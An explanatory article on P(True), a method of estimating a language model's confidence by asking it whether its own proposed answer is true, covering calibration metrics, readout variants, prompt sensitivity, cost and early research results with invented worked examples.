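# P(True): reading a language model's confidence from its judgement of its own answer

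## What P(True) measures and how confidence scores are judged

P(True) is the probability a language model gives to the word "True" when a prompt asks whether a proposed answer is true or false. For example, suppose a model answers the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" with "Thomas Jefferson". A second prompt shows the same model the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.8, its P(True) for that answer is 0.8.

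*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022), introduced the name P(True). Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a reader, or a program that acts on the answer, needs some other sign of which answers to check. P(True) provides one with an extra prompt. A good deal of the research on P(True) is about whether a score of 0.8 should be read as a four-in-five chance that the answer is right.

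### Where the 0.8 comes from

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given context, the network computes a real number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the context "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

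To write text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the context and repeats. Sampling temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. The program divides every logit by the temperature before the softmax, so in the same example a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 10 gives the four words nearly equal chances. A temperature of 1, written T = 1 in papers, leaves the distribution unchanged. To get P(True), a program doesn't need to draw a token. It reads the probability of "True" at the point where the model would give its verdict, though implementations differ in the details.

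The meaning of such a probability depends on how the model was trained. A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. The penalty at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If "True" follows some kind of context 80 per cent of the time, the average penalty is smallest when the model gives "True" a probability of 0.8. Pretraining therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text.

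But these are frequencies in text, and text contains errors, some of them deliberate. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that a good textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, and that a base model may reproduce this pattern. They argue that correctness is incidental to what a base model learns to do. Kadavath and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their analysis does not separate "the truth" from "what humans say". The definition of P(True) therefore doesn't make a score of 0.8 an 80% probability of being right. The scores may match how often answers are right, but someone has to measure that.

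Most people use instruction-tuned models, which are base models with further training. Instruction tuning continues the next-token training on instructions paired with good responses, formatted in a chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns. Preference tuning usually follows. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model preferred, and makes the preferred kind more likely. Two common techniques are RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and DPO (direct preference optimization). Because preference tuning aims for responses that judges like rather than probabilities that match frequencies, findings about P(True) in base models may not apply to instruction-tuned models.

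### Three ways to get a confidence

Answer likelihood uses the tokens of the answer itself. Suppose that the model gave "Thomas" a probability of 0.6 as the first token of its answer, and then gave "Jefferson" 0.95. The likelihood of the whole answer is the product, 0.57. Products over long answers become tiny, so researchers usually work with logarithms. For an answer of L tokens, Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, uses both of the common versions:

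summed log-likelihood = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token L)

length-averaged log-likelihood = the same sum ÷ L

Each token's probability is conditional on the question and the tokens before it. For "Thomas Jefferson", the log-probabilities sum to −0.56 and average −0.28. These convert to probabilities of 0.57 and 0.75, so the choice of formula alone changes the confidence by almost 0.2. Neither formula corrects for the other ways the model could have worded the answer, such as "Jefferson" or "It was Thomas Jefferson", each of which takes a share of the probability. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, describe this as confidence in how a claim is made rather than in the claim.

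With verbalized confidence, the model writes out a number or a phrase. A prompt in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) begins "Provide the probability that your guess is correct", and a program extracts the number from the reply. If the reply is "0.9", the model may have given the digit 9 a probability of 0.95, or it may have given it 0.4 and considered 7 and 8 almost as likely. The extracted confidence is 0.9 in both cases. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) criticises plain verbalized confidence for discarding these digit probabilities.

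P(True) takes its question from verbalized confidence and its number from the same place as answer likelihood:

| Method | Does a prompt ask about correctness? | Where the number comes from | Invented value for "Thomas Jefferson" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | No | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.57 |
| Verbalized confidence | Yes | Text that the model writes | 0.9 |
| P(True) | Yes | Probability of the token "True" | 0.8 |

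This is why Mahaut and colleagues call this kind of score a hybrid. It uses a second prompt, as verbalized confidence does, so it may be sensitive to how that prompt is worded. It also needs token probabilities, as answer likelihood does, and some commercial services do not expose them. Mahaut and colleagues note that repeated sampling can substitute for these probabilities, by asking the true/false question many times and counting how often the model answers "True". Unlike answer likelihood, P(True) puts the answer in the prompt and scores the token "True", which competes with "False" instead of with other ways of naming Jefferson. The wording of the answer can still influence the verdict, but it no longer divides up the probability directly.

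*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) classifies the methods differently. It divides them into explicit methods, where the model states a confidence, and implicit ones, where researchers infer it from token probabilities, and it counts the true/false readout as implicit. I don't think the difference matters much, because this classification considers only where the number comes from, while "hybrid" also takes the question into account. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* proposes another mixture, which is to ask for a number and then use the probabilities of its digits. Sample frequency, the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, needs neither a question about correctness nor token probabilities.

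### P(IK), the confidence before an answer

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced a score called P(IK), for "I know", whose name is easy to confuse with P(True). P(IK) is a trained prediction of whether the model will answer a question correctly, made before there is an answer.

To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each question at T = 1 and marked each one right or wrong. A question with 20 right answers appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", which pulls the prediction towards two thirds. The prediction comes from a "value head", an extra output added to the model. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) compares the two methods and notes that P(True) needs no such training.

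P(IK) and P(True) should differ when a model that usually answers a question correctly happens to sample a wrong answer. Suppose a model names the third president correctly in 27 of 30 attempts. A good P(IK) for the question is about 0.9, whatever the model writes next. If it then writes "James Monroe", a good P(True) for that answer is close to 0. P(IK) also predicts success, which doesn't always require knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with an example: a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three quarters of the time if it picks integers at random.

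### Calibration and ranking on ten invented answers

A confidence score is calibrated if, for each value p, a share p of the answers given confidence p are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of answers and is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and always has confidence 0.7 is perfectly calibrated. A single correct answer, such as that Jefferson was the third president, does not show whether a confidence of 0.8 is well calibrated.

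The table lists ten answers, six of them correct. The third column gives an invented P(True) for each answer, and the fourth gives an invented score that is far too high.

| Answer | Correct? | P(True) | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 4 | No | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 7 | No | 0.50 | 0.95 |
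| 8 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 9 | No | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 10 | No | 0.20 | 0.95 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** puts answers with similar confidence into groups, often called bins, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − mean confidence|

If we split the P(True) column into two groups of five, the upper group has a mean confidence of 0.84 and four correct answers, a gap of 0.04. The lower group has a mean of 0.40 and two correct answers, so it has no gap. The ECE is 0.02, which looks excellent. If we split the same column into five groups of two, the gaps are 0.075, 0.325, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.25, and the ECE is 0.21.

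Ten answers are far too few for a real evaluation, which is part of why the figure varies so much. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list sensitivity to the choice of groups as one of ECE's standing weaknesses. Papers also choose groups differently, so their ECEs are not directly comparable. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, while Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, use fifteen of equal width on the confidence scale.

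**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't require sorting answers into groups. Answer 1, correct at a confidence of 0.95, adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, while answer 4, wrong at a confidence of 0.80, adds 0.64. The ten terms for the P(True) column add up to 1.665, so the Brier score is about 0.17. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 gives 0.25.

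The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that no one can improve it, on average, by reporting anything other than the true chance. If an answer has a chance q of being correct and the score gives it p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q. For an answer with a true 0.8 chance of being correct, the average penalty is 0.16 at a confidence of 0.8 and about 0.20 at a confidence of 0.99.

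**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In the P(True) column, wrong answer 4 scores higher than three correct answers and wrong answer 7 scores higher than one, so 20 of the 24 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83.

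The inflated score has a higher AUROC than P(True). Every correct answer has 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95, so all 24 pairs are in order and the AUROC is 1. But its calibration is very poor. The mean confidence is 0.97 for a model that is right six times in ten, the ECE is 0.38 with two groups of five, and the Brier score is 0.36, worse than always giving 0.5. Someone who knew to set the threshold at 0.97 could use this score to accept every right answer and reject every wrong one, but someone who took 0.95 at face value would trust four wrong answers. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the order of the scores.

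*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the opposite failure is just as easy to build. If all ten answers get a confidence of 0.6, the model's overall accuracy, and are treated as one group, the ECE is 0. Yet the AUROC is 0.5, so the confidence scores are useless for picking out the mistakes. The Brier score does reflect this problem, since it is 0.24 rather than the ideal 0.

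**AURC**, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is a measure for systems that may decline to answer. Phalod sorts the answers from most to least confident, then records the error rate for the first answer, the first two, and so on. AURC is the area under the curve of this error rate against the share of questions answered, and lower is better. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the ranking. The inflated score ranks the answers perfectly, for example, but the error rate still reaches 40 per cent when all ten are included. Comparing two confidence scores by AURC is therefore cleanest when both score the same answers.

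## From the prompt to a number: how the score is computed

P(True) takes two runs of the same model, one to answer the question and one to judge the answer. Kadavath and colleagues laid out the prompt for the second run roughly like this:

> Question: Who was the third president of the United States?
>
> Proposed answer: Thomas Jefferson
>
> Is the proposed answer:
>
> (A) True
>
> (B) False
>
> The proposed answer is:

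The prompt's last line stops mid-sentence, so the natural next token is the verdict. With lettered options, the score is the probability of option A. Other versions drop the letters and score the words "True" and "False" directly. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, show the model the question and the proposed answer, then ask it to choose one of the two words. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, continue the original conversation by asking whether the previous answer was factually correct. They warn the model that the answer may be wrong and tell it to output exactly one word. Some researchers also put solved examples before the question, and they differ on whether the answer appears in the user's turn or the model's.

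The proposed answer can be text the model wrote freely, a multiple-choice option, or another model's answer. Phalod scores every option in a multiple-choice question by its length-averaged log-likelihood and submits the highest-scoring one for judgement. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have pairs of models judge a shared pool of both models' answers.

### Three readouts from one distribution

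Suppose that the second run gives these probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "True" | 0.42 |
| " True" (with a leading space) | 0.18 |
| "False" | 0.12 |
| " False" (with a leading space) | 0.03 |
| All other tokens | 0.25 |

"True" appears twice because many tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat a word with a space in front of it as a separate token. There are at least three reasonable ways to turn this table into a score:

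single-token score = P("True") = 0.42

summed score = P("True") + P(" True") = 0.60

normalised score = summed "True" ÷ (summed "True" + summed "False") = 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80

So one paper can report 0.42 and another 0.80 for the same model in the same state. The single-token score depends on incidental spacing, which Phalod tries to control by ending the prompt with a space after "Answer:". He also sums the probabilities over spellings, including uppercase ones, and then normalises. If a tokenizer has no usable tokens for the two words, his program falls back to 1 and 0.

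The normalised score can be computed from logits. For each of the two words, Phalod raises e to the power of each spelling's logit, adds the results and takes the logarithm. Subtracting the "False" figure from the "True" figure gives the log-odds, which the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), turns into a probability. In the example, the log-odds are log(0.60 ÷ 0.15) = log 4, or about 1.39, which gives a probability of 0.80. The softmax total appears in both probabilities and cancels out, so the program doesn't need to compute it.

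Normalising can change the ranking of answers. Suppose a second answer gets a total probability of 0.55 for all spellings of "True", 0.05 for "False" and 0.40 for everything else. Its summed score is 0.55, below the 0.60 for Jefferson, but its normalised score is 0.92, above Jefferson's 0.80. Which order is better depends on the other tokens. If they are mostly "Yes" and "Correct", the summed score penalises the answer only because the model used different words for "True". But the normalised score leaves out doubt that should count if the other tokens are mostly the start of "I'm not sure".

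Normalisation can also hide a failed prompt. If "True" has a probability of 0.004 and "False" has 0.001, the normalised score is still 0.80, although the model would write something else 99.5 per cent of the time. Recording the combined probability of the two words alongside the score makes such cases visible.

### When the reply opens with something else

This failure is common in practice. Some models put formatting before the verdict, and reasoning models begin with a marker that opens a stretch of thinking. Smith and Ferrie compared several ways of dealing with it, using models that take both images and text. In their experiments, several models answer the same question, each model scores its own answer, and the system submits the answer with the highest score. They tested 34 confidence scores on 20 datasets and 24 combinations of models. Their versions of P(True) include:

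- The text-only version, which ignores probabilities. It gives 1 if the reply contains "true" or a similar word such as "correct", and 0 if the reply contains "false", a similar word or an expression of uncertainty.
- The first-token version, which takes the probability of "True" at the first position of the reply, whatever the model actually writes there.
- The search version, which goes backwards from the end of the reply to the nearest "true" or "false" and takes the probability of "True" at that position.
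- The all-token version, which computes a normalised score at every position where "true" or "false" is among the 20 likeliest tokens, and averages them.

They also tried normalised forms of the first-token and search versions. Another variant multiplies the log-odds of the normalised search score by the average entropy of the original answer, which measures how widely the model spread its probability at each token. This is meant to make scores more comparable between models that give nearly every token a high probability and models that don't. The result is not a probability. For example, a score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, which become 0.29 if the average entropy is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

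The first-token version won most often, but Smith and Ferrie call its lead spurious. They traced it to one model, GLM-4.6V, which almost always opens its reply with a marker for a box around the verdict. "True" is usually still among the 20 most likely tokens at that position, so the program returns a score, but it is tiny and has little to do with the answer. On six questions printed in detail, GLM's first-token score never exceeds 0.026, while the search version gives GLM's three wrong answers 0.99, 0.82 and 0.99. For the two Qwen models, which open with the verdict, the two versions give exactly the same scores on these questions.

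Their accuracy figures for MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, show the effect on the choice of answers:

| Models answering | Best single model | First-token | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL, MiniCPM-V, Ministral and InternVL | 70.2% | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| GLM and Qwen 3.5 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 76.1% |
| GLM and Qwen 3.5 in thinking mode | 81.7% | 71.4% | 83.8% |
| Three runs of Qwen 3.5 in thinking mode | 81.7% | 81.5% | 84.1% |

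GLM alone gets 71.4 per cent. When it is paired with ordinary Qwen, the system almost always submits Qwen's answer because GLM's scores are near zero. That happens to work well on this benchmark, but it works less well on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images and where GLM is slightly better than Qwen. On OCRBench, the first-token version matches Qwen's 84.0 per cent, while the search version reaches 86.7, better than either model. When Qwen is in thinking mode, it also doesn't begin with a verdict. The first-token version then matches GLM's accuracy on MathVista exactly, presumably because GLM's meaningless scores are larger than Qwen's.

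The search version reads the right token, but it can't improve the model's judgement. It does badly with GLM and ordinary Qwen because GLM really is overconfident, and its scores reflect this. Three runs of one model have no such mismatch between their scores, and choosing among them by the search version beats the best single run by 2.4 points. Smith and Ferrie consider it the best method overall, though even the leading methods came within half a per cent of the best result in only about 30 per cent of their experiments.

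The text-only version did poorly, which suggests that the probability carries useful information beyond the word itself. Normalising made P(True) worse, which contradicts the earlier paper that the formula came from. GLM may again be part of the reason, because normalising a first-token score can remove the accidental penalty that kept its answers out. Most of the comparisons leave out the all-token version. An obvious weakness of that version is that it counts all positions equally, so a formatting marker has as much influence as the verdict. If the marker has 0.004 on "True" and 0.001 on "False", its normalised score is 0.8. If the verdict has 0.95 and 0.05, its score is 0.95, and the average of the two is 0.875.

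All of these results are about choosing between answers, and they don't measure calibration.

Thinking models raise a further problem, even for a program that finds the right token. By the time the model writes its verdict, its reasoning is part of the context. The probability of "True" at that point is conditional on one particular chain of reasoning, while the model's overall probability is an average over all the chains it might have written:

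P(True) = Σ P(reasoning r) × P(True, given r)

Suppose half of a model's reasoning chains end in a firm judgement that the answer is right, and half in a firm judgement that it is wrong. The overall P(True) is about 0.5, but any single run gives a score close to 1 or 0, so estimating the average requires several runs. This matters for comparisons such as those of Yang and colleagues, who use P(True) as one of their confidence scores for models with thinking switched on and off.

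### When the interface hides the probabilities

Someone who runs an open-weight model can read the full probability distribution over the next token, but commercial interfaces show only part of it. When Xia and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, they could only use methods that need no more than the 20 most likely tokens. P(True) was one of these methods, because "True" and "False" are usually among those 20 after a well-designed prompt.

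The program needs a rule for when "True" or "False" is missing from the list of returned tokens. Smith and Ferrie used only the top 20 tokens for every model to save computation. If "False" is missing, they use the probability of "True" as the score, and if "True" is missing, they use 1 minus the probability of "False". This works well if the remaining word has nearly all of the probability. But if "False" has 0.60 and "True" is missing, the rule gives a score of 0.40, which is far too high. "True" can't be more likely than any of the other 19 tokens in the list, and together they share at most 0.40, so "True" has at most 0.02. The normalised score would then be at most about 0.03. A program could avoid most of this error by giving the missing word a probability close to zero.

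Some interfaces return no probabilities, but repeated sampling can still estimate a score. Which score it estimates depends on how replies other than "True" and "False" are counted. In the Jefferson example, 100 samples would contain about 60 replies of "True", 15 of "False" and 25 others. Dividing 60 by 100 estimates the summed score, while discarding the 25 other replies and dividing 60 by 75 estimates the normalised score.

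Sampling also gives a coarse score. Ten samples can only give scores in steps of 0.1, and chance adds a larger error. If the underlying probability is 0.8, ten samples contain exactly eight "True" verdicts only 30 per cent of the time, and all ten are "True" 11 per cent of the time. The standard error at that probability, √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), is 0.13 for ten samples and 0.04 for a hundred. Confident answers often tie. For example, answers with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.999 will usually both get ten out of ten, although their token probabilities differ.

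The samples also have to come from the unmodified distribution. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.8 and "False" 0.2, a sampling temperature of 0.5 raises the share of "True" to 0.94. At a temperature of 0, every sample is the more likely word.

### How much the wording of the prompt moves the score

Xia and colleagues measured how stable P(True) and nine other confidence scores are when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. They tested 11 models on 1,000 short factual questions from each of four datasets. Every model answered every question under ten differently worded instructions, such as "Answer the question as short as possible", with no randomness in the choice of tokens. For each question, they kept the prompts whose answers meant the same as the default prompt's answer, and took the standard deviation of the confidence across those prompts. Their robustness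 score is 1 minus the average of these standard deviations.

Keeping the answer fixed prevents differences in accuracy from affecting the comparison of calibration between prompts. Yang and colleagues show that a more accurate model can have a lower ECE even if its confidence is the same. A model that always has a confidence of 0.9 has an ECE of 0.3 if it is right 60 per cent of the time, and 0.2 if it is right 70 per cent of the time. Their point is about comparing models, but a prompt that improves accuracy would have the same effect.

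P(True) had a robustness of 0.93 on two of the question sets and 0.95 on the other two, so the score typically moved by 0.05 to 0.07. Its robustness for GPT-4o averaged 0.976 over the four sets. Length-averaged likelihood was about as robust as P(True), at 0.94 to 0.95, and verbalized confidence was more robust, at 0.98 to 0.99.

An average movement of 0.05 can hide some very large changes. Xia and colleagues print the scores of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that correctly named the anode as the electrode where oxidation occurs. Its P(True) was 1.00 under five of the instructions and 0.00 under the other five. When a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model was asked which element has the symbol Ti, its P(True) was below 0.1 under eight instructions and was 0.65 and 0.84 under the other two. A score that is 0 under half the instructions and 1 under the rest has a standard deviation of 0.5.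 If one answer in ten varied this much and the others never moved, the average would be 0.05. The published averages don't distinguish this from a small change in every answer, though the two would have quite different consequences for someone who accepts answers above a threshold.

A score that never changes gets a perfect 1 for robustness, so Xia and colleagues also measured how much each score changes when the answer changes. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, compared the scores of the largest and smallest groups, and subtracted the variation within the largest. The difference for P(True) was 0.18 to 0.28, the highest of the ten methods on three of the four question sets. For verbalized confidence it was only 0.03 to 0.08, so part of that method's robustness comes from giving similar scores to different answers. The difference for P(True) was larger when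 one of the two answers was right and the other wrong (0.35) than when both were right or both wrong (0.23). A new answer seems to move P(True) several times as much as a new instruction does, though the two measures aren't in quite the same units.

The robustness figures come from ten prompts that reword the instruction to answer the question but leave the true/false question unchanged. I would expect P(True) to be more sensitive to the wording of the true/false question, because it depends on that question directly. When Xia and colleagues reworded the request for a verbalized confidence, its robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913, although some of their rewordings also changed the scale, for example from a number to a phrase such as "Highly Likely". Phalod reworded the true/false question and found that some smaller models were sensitive to it. I would therefore treat 0.05 to 0.07 as a low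 estimate of how far P(True) moves between two reasonable prompts.

### What one judgement costs

A language model needs a separate run of the network for each token it generates, but it processes a prompt much faster because it handles all the prompt's tokens in parallel. The extra work for P(True) is mostly prompt processing. The program needs the probabilities at only one position, so a model that opens with its verdict has to generate at most one token.

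How much reading depends on the prompt. Software for running models can store its intermediate results for text that the model has already processed, a technique known as caching. If the true/false question continues the original conversation, as in the experiments of Smith and Ferrie, the model only has to read the new question. They describe the added cost as minimal. If the program instead copies the question and answer into a new template, the model has to read them again. The table gives invented but realistic token counts for a question of 15 tokens and a true/false prompt that adds 30:

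| | Answer of 3 tokens | Answer of 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed to produce the answer | 18 | 815 |
| Extra tokens to read, new template | 48 | 845 |
| Extra tokens to read, cached conversation | 30 | 30 |

For a short answer, the judgement involves more tokens than the answer did, with or without caching. The extra computation is small for each question but adds up over millions of them, and answer likelihood avoids it because it needs no second run. For a long answer, a new template roughly doubles the number of tokens processed, but the waiting time grows by much less because the model reads the 845 prompt tokens in parallel, whereas it had to write the 800 answer tokens one by one. With caching, the extra work is under 4 per cent of the original.

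These figures assume that the model gives its verdict immediately. A thinking model may write hundreds of tokens before it reaches "True" or "False", and can easily take longer to judge a short answer than a non-thinking model would take to write one. Sampling ten verdicts takes little compute if each is one word and the program caches the prompt, but a thinking model has to write a separate chain of reasoning for each verdict.

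## Early results in pretrained models

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models shared one architecture and training setup, so differences in their results show the effect of size. Three of the five test sets require short answers. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, Lambada contains passages with the last word missing, and an arithmetic set ranges from one-digit sums to products of three-digit numbers. The other two require long answers. GSM8k contains school maths problems, for which the model writes out its working, and HumanEval contains programming problems, for which it writes short Python functions.

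In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, published the same year (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained language models to express their confidence about arithmetic in words. Kadavath and colleagues describe the paper as quite similar to their own work and note that it also studies a signal analogous to P(True).

### From lettered options to true or false

Kadavath and colleagues first checked whether models were calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions, before asking them about their own answers. The prompt labelled each option with a letter, and the researchers took the model's probability for that letter as its confidence in the option. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks from many researchers, and even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on popular misconceptions. Larger models were better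 calibrated in almost all cases, and including five solved examples in the prompt improved calibration further.

The question's format affected calibration a good deal. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out its chosen option in full, the default format in BIG Bench, than when it answered with the option's letter. Answering with a letter avoids splitting an answer's probability among different wordings.

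But good calibration on lettered options doesn't guarantee a good P(True). The probabilities of the letters add up to about 1, so the model only has to compare the options with each other. Suppose the question about the third president offers only James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington. The model might give Adams 0.6 because he seems the closest of the three, whereas a good P(True) for Adams would be near 0.

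Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above" to test whether models could judge if each option was correct. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, fell sharply, and the model's confidence in the last option became badly calibrated. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples didn't help. If the right answers are spread evenly over four letters, "none of the above" is correct for a quarter of the questions, so a model that normally gets 60 per cent would drop to 45 per cent if it never chose it.

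Later models have the same weakness to very different degrees. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) describes a harsher test, which replaces the correct option with "none of the above", so that this is always the right answer. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored above 48.5 per cent in any setting. The hypothesis in the paper's title would explain the low scores, since a model that selects the least incorrect option would tend to pick one of the wrong answers rather than reject them all. *None of the Others* (2025) extends the test to reasoning models such as o3-mini and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy fell by between 10 and 92.5 per cent of its original value, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models on the original questions, had a particularly large drop.

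Kadavath and colleagues got much better results by removing the list of options. For each BIG Bench question, they used the true/false prompt to ask separately about the correct option and a random wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated on this task too, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. It could evidently judge an answer in isolation, so its trouble with "none of the above" may have come more from the phrase itself. *None of the Others* suggests that models learn in pretraining that the phrase is rarely the right choice.

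### When the model judges its own samples

Kadavath and colleagues then replaced the human-written options with answers that the model had sampled at T = 1. They expected these to be harder to judge, because a wrong option in an exam may be something the model would never write, while a wrong answer it sampled is at least somewhat plausible to the model. An experiment by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* supports this explanation. They had models choose between their own answers to trivia questions, and the task became much easier when the wrong answers were replaced with correct answers to other questions.

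With a fixed prompt and a single proposed answer, the 52-billion-parameter model gave noticeably higher scores to its correct answers than to its wrong ones, but the scores were poorly calibrated. Typical answers scored close to 0.5 regardless of how likely they were to be correct, and nearly all the arithmetic answers scored above 0.5.

Kadavath and colleagues call these runs "zero-shot", meaning that the prompt had no examples from the test itself. The term normally means that a prompt has no solved examples at all, but theirs had six, which they wrote by hand and used for every test set. Three of the six have the verdict "True" and three have "False", which may have pulled the scores towards 0.5. They used the first prompt they tried and did not optimise it, so these results probably understate what the models could do.

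When the prompt instead contained 20 examples from the same test set, calibration became reasonably good, but AUROC improved much less. (In the charts that compare the two prompts, the model also saw several of its own answers to each question.) This pattern makes sense if the examples mostly teach the model how often answers are right. Suppose a model is right on 20 per cent of the questions but its scores cluster around 0.5, so that the average gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.3. Twenty examples, about four of them with the verdict "True", show the model that right answers are uncommon. If all its scores move down towards 0.2 and stay in the same order, the gap closes and the AUROC doesn't change. A result from Jiang and colleagues is compatible with this explanation. When they doubled and tripled the number of examples for Llama 2 chat models, the models became only slightly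 better at choosing between their own answers, and not consistently.

Since the 20 examples came from the test set, they matched the questions in topic, format and difficulty. To get the same calibration on a new kind of question, someone first has to collect answers and mark them right or wrong. The 2022 results don't show how well examples from one subject would work for another.

P(True) was also useful as a filter. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this gap in accuracy grew with model size. Under the fixed prompt, nearly every arithmetic answer scored above 0.5, so that threshold had almost no effect. On HumanEval and GSM8k, however, the fixed prompt seemed to make a better filter than the prompt with 20 examples. Kadavath and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the length of the answers.

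The Brier scores are harder to interpret. On arithmetic, GSM8k and HumanEval, they don't improve with size as one might expect, because the smallest models are nearly always wrong. A small model that is right 2 per cent of the time and gives every answer a P(True) of 0 has a Brier score of 0.02, where lower is better. A large model that is right half the time might separate its right answers from its wrong ones well and still have a Brier score of 0.15. Similarly, a small model's calibration curve can look good because the model calls everything false.

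### Whose answers are easiest to judge

Kadavath and colleagues also had models of each size judge the answers of models of every other size. Larger models were better judges, and smaller models' answers were easier to judge, whichever model did the judging. So a large model evaluating its own answers is a better judge but has harder answers to judge. AUROC still rose with size, which is a stronger result than if all the models had judged the same answers.

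This finding has held up well. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, repeated the exercise with base models from the Llama 2 and Qwen 2 families, measuring how much accuracy improves when a judge filters another model's answers. The improvement grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the model that wrote the answers. Some of the shrinkage could be because better models leave less room for improvement, but this can't explain the 2022 result, since AUROC doesn't depend on the share of right answers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) likewise reports that a judge caught more of a weaker model's mistakes, so with the same judge, a weaker model could come close to the final accuracy of a stronger one.

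### Does verification improve faster than generation?

Kadavath and colleagues found that keeping only answers with P(True) above 0.5 raised accuracy over the overall rate by more in larger models. They suggested that verification improves faster than generation as models grow, and connected this with the intuition that checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

The growing difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because it can appear even if the model's judgement doesn't improve at all. Imagine a judge that always accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Only the share of right answers changes:

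| Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of accepted answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 30% | 53% | 23 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |

As accuracy rises from 2 to 30 per cent, the benefit of filtering grows from 3 points to 23, even though the judge has not improved. The rise in AUROC is therefore better evidence that larger models judge more accurately. But guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and an accuracy near 0 on open questions, so there is no obvious way to compare how fast the two rose.

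Another problem is that these results pool answers to different questions. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard one ten times and gets one right. It gives every answer to the easy question a P(True) of 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1. Keeping only the answers that score above 0.5 raises accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent, and the AUROC is 0.90. But the model has only recognised which question is easy, which P(IK) could do without seeing an answer. Its scores are good enough for deciding which answers a person should check, but they can't help a program choose the best of several answers to the same question.

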